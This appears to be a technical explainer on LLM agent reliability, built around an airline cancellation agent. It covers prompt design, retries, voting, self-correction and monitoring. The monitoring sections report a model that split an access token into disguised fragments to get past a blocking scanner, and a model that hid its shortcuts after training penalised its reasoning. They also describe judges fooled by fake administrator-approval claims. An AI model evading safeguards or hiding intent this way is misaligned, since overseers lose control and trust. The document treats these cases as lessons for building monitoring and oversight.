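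Results are mixed on whether optimized prompts carry over to other models and benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often does not carry over to another, and that switching models does not remove the problem. Optimizing on a small set of examples makes the problem worse. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the score on those examples may then be a poor estimate of the score on new ones. An operator who optimized on 30 of the 50 airline tasks would have 20 left for testing, and even 20 successes in a row would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14%.

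### Different words for the same request

Even a well-tested prompt has to work with whatever customers write. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how much small changes to a request affect whether models follow it. They started from 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each they made nine variants: three rewordings, three with an extra requirement, and three with a changed detail or setting. A model passes a case only if it succeeds on the original and all nine variants.

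Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 did best. It met 95.9% of the original requests, but it succeeded on all ten versions of a request in only 78.4% of cases. Rewording alone caused fewer failures than adding a requirement. GPT-5 passed the original and three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and the original and three versions with an extra requirement in 86.5%. If the ten versions had failed independently at the original rate, GPT-5 would have passed about 66% of cases, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. The experiment used temperature-zero decoding by default. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many requests fail.

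The operator's own text can have similar effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that lower performance. When they inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into a prompt for competition mathematics, GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of replacing it with its answer. They were searching for the worst case, so this result isn't typical of ordinary edits. But a person proofreading that prompt would have been unlikely to predict the drop, and only new tests would have revealed it.

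### Adding more rules

The natural reaction to an agent's mistake is to add a rule to its prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured what happens as rules accumulate. Five models wrote short essays given 10 to 160 rules, such as a required closing sentence or a forbidden word, and a program checked whether they followed each rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
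|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

The figures are the share of essays that broke no rule. They would fall as rules were added even if the model followed each rule just as reliably, because each rule is another chance to fail. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, about 77% of its essays would have broken no rule, and only 24% did. So it followed each rule less reliably when it had more of them. Formatting the rules as a list, a table or prose made no consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5.

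The rules in such tests differ in difficulty, so it is hard to isolate the effect of adding more of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used rules that all require the same kind of task, replacing one particular word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to about 18.

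The collapse at 80 rules does not directly apply to an airline policy, which has fewer than ten cancellation rules. Most of the policy's rules also apply only to some requests, whereas an essay must satisfy all its rules at once. Real system prompts are still difficult because they mix conditions, exceptions and descriptions of tools. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes AgentIF, a benchmark built from real agents' instructions. The best model tested on it fully satisfied fewer than 30% of those instructions.

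### As the conversation grows

A rule in the system prompt also loses influence over a long conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, with requirements taken from real users. When the user set one requirement at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three requirements set at the start, and by 63% with three added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single requirement and 40% when requirements accumulated. A language model graded the answers and wrongly failed about one compliant answer in nine, which lowers all the scores but does not easily explain their decline.

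When the user replaced an old requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell again, faster than before. A recent instruction therefore works well even late in a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes one proposed explanation for the decline, which is that as other text builds up, the system prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when computing the next.

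If so, repeating the instructions should help. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested this with programming agents, using four models and 21,120 runs. The system prompt gave the agent a plan for fixing a reported bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, then check the change. Nothing enforced the plan, and some agents skipped the reproduction test. One kept writing the test before changing the code even when the plan put it afterwards. Inserting the plan again every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, though only one of them followed the plan noticeably better. A plan with a step missing could lead to worse results than no plan.

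Zhang and colleagues also found that prompt text worked better beside the user's latest message than in the system prompt. At points where Qwen3-235B repeated a finished step 21% of the time, adding an accurate checklist to the system prompt did not change the rate, but placing the same checklist beside the message cut it to 10%. A direct instruction that the step was done and must not be repeated cut the rate to 9% in the system prompt and 1% beside the message. With real tool calls, the rates were lower but the pattern was the same. Such an instruction depends on software that already tracks whether the step is done, and the model can still disobey it.

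### Ranking the operator above the customer

Instructions from customers, web pages and tool results can conflict with the operator's. Model developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, then text returned by tools. Deciding which instruction prevails in a conflict is a separate skill from satisfying a given instruction, as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains.

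Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule precisely in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI. They start with a set $A$ of acceptable responses, which at first contains every possible response, and go through the sources in order of rank. For each source, $C$ is the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. If $A$ and $C$ overlap, $A \cap C$ becomes the new $A$. If they don't, $A$ stays the same and the model should ignore the conflicting instructions.

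The agent should honour a customer's request for a reply in Spanish, which is compatible with the cancellation policy, but disregard an incompatible request, such as one to ignore the 24-hour limit.

Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour by giving GPT-5 Mini simple high-ranked instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret, while a second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make it break them. The second model tested and improved each message, and a short program graded the responses. Other exercises penalized refusals of harmless requests, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

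Average success over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model's replies, so about one in eight of those attacks still worked. The training slightly lowered the model's scores for ordinary chat.

Models can still give too much weight to a user's request after such training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lack cases in which two sources give the model different goals, rather than one source restricting how it pursues the other's goal. Adding such cases improved two smaller models on tasks they had not seen in training.

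Even perfect ranking of instructions would not solve the airline's problem. The customer who falsely claims to have booked this morning gives no instruction that conflicts with the policy, but an agent that accepts the claim can break the policy while trying to follow it.

### The cancellation policy as a prompt

These experiments suggest that the airline's prompt should state the policy completely, including conditions that seem obvious. The project instructions that Zhang and colleagues first used left out the rule that each step is performed only once. Adding it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 27% to 38%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model that reasoned before each reply, went from succeeding in 16 of 32 projects to succeeding in all 32, although 32 runs without a failure support only a failure rate below about 9%.

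The prompt should also tell the agent to take booking facts from the record. When a customer asks to cancel, the software can repeat the cancellation conditions beside the latest message. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 52% when the software showed the model the current state as text.

Another model can behave very differently under the same policy text. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, rarely attempted a forbidden change, and a gate could have caught such an attempt in only 3.5% of its conversations. A failure rate measured with one model is therefore a poor predictor of its replacement's rate, and it doesn't guarantee how either model will behave.

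### Where a prompt is the only tool

Some of what the airline wants from its agent can't be defined in a way that a program could check. The agent should refuse a grieving passenger kindly. It should notice when someone who asks to cancel would be better off changing the date, and recognize that "my doctor says I can't fly" is a health reason. An operator who cannot retrain the model has to describe such goals in words, perhaps with examples, and rely on the model's judgment.

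Enforcing these judgments with a strict check can lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognize from free text when to do something it planned earlier. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it only saw a record of its plans, and 70% to 72% when a gate controlled its actions. With Qwen3.6-35B, a gate enforced another model call's judgment about which actions were due. It blocked about 22 actions per run, of which 17 should have gone ahead, and the agent's score fell to 55%, below the 63% it achieved with no help.

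The prompt also has to get the agent to act, which no gate can do. For example, the agent should offer to cancel for an insured passenger who is ill and does not know the policy covers this.

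## Retries, voting and self-correction

Even a good prompt leaves some failures, so many operators run the model more than once. There are four common procedures:

- In a retry, a validator rejects a finished output and the software asks the model for another.
- In best-of-n selection, the software collects $n$ outputs, scores each one and keeps the best.
- In a majority vote, the software collects several answers to the same question and takes the most common one.
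- In self-correction, the model reads its own answer and revises it.

Retries and best-of-n selection need a check or score that separates good outputs from bad ones. Voting works only if different runs make different mistakes, and self-correction works only if the model detects a mistake it has just made. All four have to happen before the agent acts. The airline's software can discard a draft tool call and request another, but a better answer is too late once the software has cancelled a booking.

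### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose 5% of the agent's tool calls are malformed, the validator makes no mistakes and the attempts are independent. The probability that three attempts all fail is then $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, which is one request in 8,000.

Now suppose that 1% of requests fail every time, perhaps because the model always miscopies a certain kind of reservation number. For the overall rate to stay at 5%, the other 99% must fail about 4.04% of the time. The failure rate after $n$ attempts is then

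$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0404^{\,n}$$

This gives 1.16% after two attempts and 1.01% after three, which is about 80 times the first estimate. No number of retries brings it below 1%. The airline can't tell which case it is in from the 5% figure alone. It has to run the same requests several times and see whether the same ones keep failing.

Retries can help real agents much less than they would if each attempt were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares published results for programming agents with what independence would predict. One agent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt, so five independent attempts should have solved 86.7%, but five fresh starts solved only 49.5%. Another agent rose from 76.1% to 81.2% after three consecutive attempts at each task, when independence predicts 98.6%. The paper attributes the second agent's shortfall to failed attempts that stay in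 the model's input and mislead it. That may be part of the cause, but some tasks are also harder than others, and this difference in difficulty alone produced the first agent's larger shortfall.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) had nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, using software that allowed up to three retries for each output. Of 973 runs, 948 finished, and 24 of the 25 that did not finish used Claude Haiku 4.5. That model's 475 first attempts all failed because it put formatting marks around the JSON. Retries repaired 451 of them. In the other 24, the same text field was over its length limit on every attempt.

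The validator had hidden this problem because, while the formatting marks were there, it reported only that the JSON was unreadable. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the message about length just once before its retries ran out. Verma recommends removing the marks first and then reporting any remaining errors, but did not test whether models would then fix them.

Other experiments also suggest that a retry helps more when it gives the model new information. In the text-based games of *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), raising the limit from four calls to eight made no difference when the model saw only raw error messages. When the message also gave details such as what the check had expected, one of the two models kept improving up to six calls. But *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resisted correction even when the feedback came from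 a source with nearly complete correct answers. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), silent retries worked better because models that saw their error often repeated the invalid query.

For the airline, "No reservation has this number; this customer's reservations are as follows" is therefore a better error message than "invalid call". If the model still repeats the mistake, the software can remove the failed attempt from the input and try again.

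### When the check makes mistakes

A validator for the content of an answer is usually less dependable than one for its format. Suppose that 70% of answers are right and all of these pass, while 10% of the wrong ones pass too. Out of 100 answers, the validator accepts 70 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.10} \approx 96\%$$

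Each retry is an independent attempt with the same odds, so an accepted answer has a 96% chance of being correct whether it came on the first attempt or the tenth. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises the share of requests that get an accepted answer from 73% to 98%, but it also raises the share that get a wrong one from 3% to 4%.

Retries also lower the accuracy of accepted answers if some requests are harder than others. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the requests and 45% on the other half, which still averages 70%. First attempts that pass the check are right 96% of the time, but if the software retries until every request has an accepted answer, the figure falls to 94%, because the hard requests fail the check most often and so make up most of the retries.

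Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limit holds however much computing power an operator uses. In their programming tests, wrong answers from weaker models were also more likely to pass, so no amount of resampling lets a weak model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they accounted for the harm of accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Improving the check helps much more than adding attempts. If only 1% of wrong answers passed in the example above, 99.6% of accepted answers would be right.

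Best-of-n selection has the same weakness. A perfect scoring method would find a right answer whenever at least one of the $n$ outputs was right, but when scoring is imperfect, each extra output is also another chance for a wrong answer to get the top score. The airline could use best-of-n selection to choose the kindest of several refusals, since kindness is better judged by comparison than by pass or fail.

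### Taking a majority vote

Voting needs no validator. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the agent may cancel, and the runs are independent. If each run is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99%. If each run is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%. More votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right.

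On hard questions, the right answer often appears among a model's answers but too rarely to win a vote. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found this pattern on many of them.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three older OpenAI models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate in high-agreement cases was 28%. A smaller check of Claude models up to Opus 4.7 also found confident errors in the strongest model.

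Voting would not help with the customer who falsely claims to have booked this morning. Without an outside check, the models that Reddy and colleagues tested almost never handled that customer correctly, so almost all the votes would have been wrong. A split vote can still be useful for identifying requests that the agent could pass to a person.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports one striking success for voting, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing.

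Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The call contains only the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. The software keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

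$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The chance of completing all $s$ steps is the chance that voting gets one step right, raised to the power $s$. If the model makes one error in 1,000 attempts at a step and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers are more often wrong and tend to be wrong on the same steps. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, MAKER made every move correctly.

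The success depended on the researchers supplying the strategy and dividing the task into steps, each with a short answer that software could compare exactly. It also depended on the model being right far more than half the time on each step and rarely making the same error twice. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. The full run still had a few unusually hard steps, one of which took 18 rounds.

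*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on a puzzle where errors do tend to fall on the same steps. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The prompt again gave the strategy, and an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with $n=11$, 16% with $n=12$ and none with $n=13$, which takes only 195 moves. It made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting confirmed those errors.

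Length did not cause the failures, since GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle in every run at $n=14$, in none at $n=15$ and in 96% of runs at $n=16$. Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and an earlier one, then combining the predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate at $n=13$ from zero to 76%.

### Asking several models

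The hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed from model to model, which suggests that a vote among different models might avoid errors at those steps. But on other tasks, models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

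In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Correlation also makes a panel smaller than it looks. If $n$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

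$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

Those shared failures limit any method that picks one of the models' answers, because the pick is wrong whenever every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. This was about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, although it rests on only 17 problems.

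An airline might instead have a second model approve each cancellation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one of their experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model wrongly approves 10% of forbidden cancellations, that change reduces the share that both approve from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that mixing families had a small and inconsistent effect on shared mistakes, so the airline would do better to choose a reviewer for its accuracy than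 for coming from a different family.

### Asking the model to correct itself

Models often overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this by presenting the same error either as the model's own work or as coming from outside. The "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognize many of these errors but did not check for them on their own.

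Asking a model to revise its answer can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. For two of the models, the table gives the share of all answers that changed from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong.

| Task | Haiku 4.5: wrong to right | Haiku 4.5: right to wrong | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: wrong to right | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: right to wrong |
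|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | 17.9% | 0% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 8.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |

Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors in the logic task, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. On the hard reasoning questions, Haiku 4.5 lost slightly more right answers through self-correction than it gained.

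Outside feedback is more dependable than self-correction. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares experiments on arithmetic, planning and programming. Self-correction alone often lowered accuracy, while feedback from a sound checker or a stronger source raised it in every case listed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in its answers without feedback and 89% with it, and a small model went from 26% to 53%. Feedback can also come from ordinary software, such as the spreadsheet program that the business agent in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) used to recalculate its results. A separate model was better at judging those results than the model that had produced them.

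So a prompt such as "check your decision" may do little for the airline. If the prompt instead shows the booking record beside the draft call and asks the model to compare the dates, the check is easy, more like the one in the logic task.

### A cancellation that raises no error

Retries can fix only the failures that a check detects, and most of gpt-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks raised no error. For example, the software treats a forbidden cancellation as a success, so no validator rejects it and no retry follows. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* notes the same limit for programs that pass their visible tests but fail hidden ones.

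The airline could add a validator that compares each draft call with the booking record. That would catch the forbidden cancellation, but the improvement would come from the check rather than the retry, which would only give the agent a chance to do something better, such as explaining the refusal.

### A payment charged twice

A retry can also cause harm. Suppose the agent tries to charge a customer for a flight change and the request times out. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card and its reply was lost. In the second case, a retry could charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes that software check whether the charge exists before retrying.

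*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents handle such failures in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked first, and repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of episodes.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the second problem. Until a delayed charge appears, every check gives the same result as if the request had never arrived. An agent that eventually completes the payment when a request is lost must send a second request at some point. If the delay is long enough, it will also send one when the first request is only delayed, and the customer pays twice. Waiting before retrying works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

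The solution is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The caller attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the payment. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. Setting a reservation's status to "cancelled" is idempotent without a key, but issuing the refund is not.

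When every action in Li's simulation accepted a key, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When software attached the keys, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once. Agents' reports cannot replace the keys, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

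Models can also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled an "alternative key string" in the prompt, but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled a "candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time.

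The software should therefore create the key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the action, its contents and the time interval in which it happens. With this method, a late retry could fall into the next interval and get a new key, while two genuine payments of the same amount could share one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifying actions by their contents can suppress legitimate ones. It is safer to create one key for each intended payment, store it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. The same paper points out that this still does not correct an action that was wrong the first time.

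## Monitoring a running system

A forbidden cancellation raises no error, so the airline discovers it only if a person or a program examines what the agent did. Monitoring means observing a running system and reporting on it without approving each step, so the report may come after the booking is gone. OpenAI offers a service that monitors agents built on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that an action may already be complete when the service flags it. Stopping the agent at that point does not reverse the action.

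A monitor does not have to judge an action immediately, so it can use information that did not exist when the agent acted, such as a complaint the customer makes the next day. It can also spend longer on a difficult case without keeping the customer waiting.

### From the log to new tests

The airline first has to record enough to reconstruct each decision. The log should contain the conversation, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool call with its result, and the state of the booking at the time. Ordinary software should write the log, because Li's experiment with duplicated actions showed that an agent's own account of its actions is unreliable.

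A program can then compare every logged cancellation with the booking date, the cabin class and the flight's status. It finds every breach of those conditions as long as the recorded facts are right. Other failures, such as a misleading statement about a refund, take judgment to detect. For these, the airline can use a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) and have people review some of the conversations.

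Confirmed failures can become tests for the next version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes doing this with a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran.

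OpenAI paused access, built tests from such failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable alone. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and what they missed was low in severity. Experience like this is a better reason to keep updating safeguards than Vassilev's proof.

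### How many conversations to review

Suppose the agent misleads a customer about a refund in one conversation out of 10,000. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations at random, the probability that they find at least one such failure is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

For a 95% chance they would have to read about 30,000, which is the rule of three in reverse.

Reviewers can do much better by choosing where to look. Suppose a simple rule picks out the 2% of conversations in which the agent named a refund date or the customer wrote again within a week, and that these contain 80% of the failures. The failure rate among them is

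$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.02} = 0.4\%$$

or one in 250. Reading 1,000 of these conversations finds at least one failure with a probability of 98%.

Customers' reactions are a promising basis for such a rule. At the airline, a customer who was not helped might repeat a question or ask for a human. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that the user was not helped, including signs of problems the user had not noticed.

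But a customer who got a cancellation the rules forbid has no reason to complain, so selecting conversations by complaints would miss this failure. Reviewers should also read some conversations at random. Even if they read 200 from outside the selected 2% and found no failures, the failure rate there could still be as high as 1.5%. Targeted sampling is good for finding examples of a failure, but measuring the overall rate requires a large random sample.

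### Alerts on drift

Drift is a change over time in the requests or in the agent's behaviour. It might follow a new model version, a revised prompt or a different mix of customers. To detect it, the airline can track a simple figure, such as the share of cancellation requests the agent refuses, and set an alert for changes too large to be chance.

If the agent normally refuses 20% of $n$ requests a day, the daily refusal rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/n}$. For an airline with 10,000 requests a day, that is 0.4 percentage points, so an alert set at three standard deviations goes off below 18.8% or above 21.2%. For an airline with 200 requests a day, the limits are about 11.5% and 28.5%. A faulty update that raised refusals to 25% would trigger the larger airline's alert on the first day, but the smaller airline would need several days of data to distinguish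 the increase from chance.

Rare failures are harder to track. At one failure per 10,000 runs, the larger airline expects one a day, and it will see two or more on about 26% of days even if nothing has changed. If the rate doubled, the airline could hardly tell from one day's count. Over a month, the increase from about 30 failures to 60 would be clear if the airline detected them all.

Tracking more figures also produces more false alarms. A normally distributed daily figure crosses a three-standard-deviation limit about one day in 370, so an airline tracking 50 independent figures would get roughly one false alarm a week. Some alerts will reflect a real change that is not a failure, such as when a storm grounds flights and many more customers qualify to cancel. A mistake that the agent has made at the same rate since launch will never trigger a drift alert.

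### When the judge is wrong

A model judge can grade every conversation, which seems to make sampling unnecessary. But its mistakes distort the measured rate, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate the effect. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are right, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. The share of all answers that it passes is

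$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The paper's illustration is a judge that fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and an agent that is right 50% of the time scores 60%. The judge makes the good agent look worse than it is and the bad one look better. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

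To use it, the operator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of answers labeled by people. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations do not account for the judge's error rates in this way, and instead treat its verdicts as the truth or rely on rough remedies, such as combining verdicts from several prompts.

The correction works poorly when failures are rare. If a million conversations include 100 failures, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations will flag 90 failures and 9,999 good conversations. The uncorrected estimate of the failure rate is then about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

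The airline can correct this by subtracting the false alarms, but it needs to know their rate almost exactly. If it assumes 1% when the rate is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate is still twelve times too high. If the rate is really 0.9%, the estimate is negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about a million labelled conversations. The judge is still very useful for choosing which conversations people should read, because 1,000 flagged conversations would contain about nine real failures, while 1,000 random ones would probably contain none.

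Comparing two agents adds another risk, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. An operator who calibrates the judge on only one agent can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the airline's old agent is right 80% of the time and its new one 75%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from both, but it passes 30% of the old agent's wrong answers and 50% of the new agent's, perhaps because they are better written. If the airline corrects both scores with the old agent's error rates, it gets 80% for the old agent and 83% for the new one, so it would switch to the worse agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed such a reversal on real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and warns that the wrong conclusion can appear highly certain.

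Error rates differ partly because models miss some of the same errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a GPT model grading another GPT model's clinical text and passing errors that neither can reliably detect. Judge models also generate made-up facts, so a second model is not automatically an independent check.

Judges can raise false alarms and miss violations. The judge in *SEQUOR* wrongly failed some compliant answers, and most of the models in Ray's tests missed more violations when the text falsely claimed an administrator's approval. A customer can put such a claim in any conversation that a judge reads.

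A hallucination detector looks for statements that are false or unsupported. One type compares each statement with a source, such as the airline's refund policy, and would catch the false promise of a refund tomorrow. It cannot catch errors in the source. Another type asks the model the same question several times and flags answers that disagree, so it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. In Ding's experiment, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time on about 37% of the science questions. A detector that flagged only questions with less than 80% agreement would have missed all of these errors.

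### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning might find the sentence "the record shows an earlier date, but the customer seems sure", which would explain a forbidden cancellation better than the tool call alone and might reveal the mistake before the agent makes the call.

This signal can disappear if developers train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

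Earlier OpenAI research, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, found similarly that training a model to avoid certain thoughts "can cause a model to hide its intent". Reading the thoughts without training against them does not create this danger. Even then, the reasoning may be incomplete, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that it does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

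The airline can use suspicious reasoning to choose conversations for review, but it shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that a cancellation was allowed. It should also be careful about using a reasoning monitor to score prompts in an optimizer such as GEPA, because the optimizer might select prompts under which the agent breaks the policy just as often but mentions it less.

### A large monitoring system

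OpenAI combines several of these methods to monitor its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

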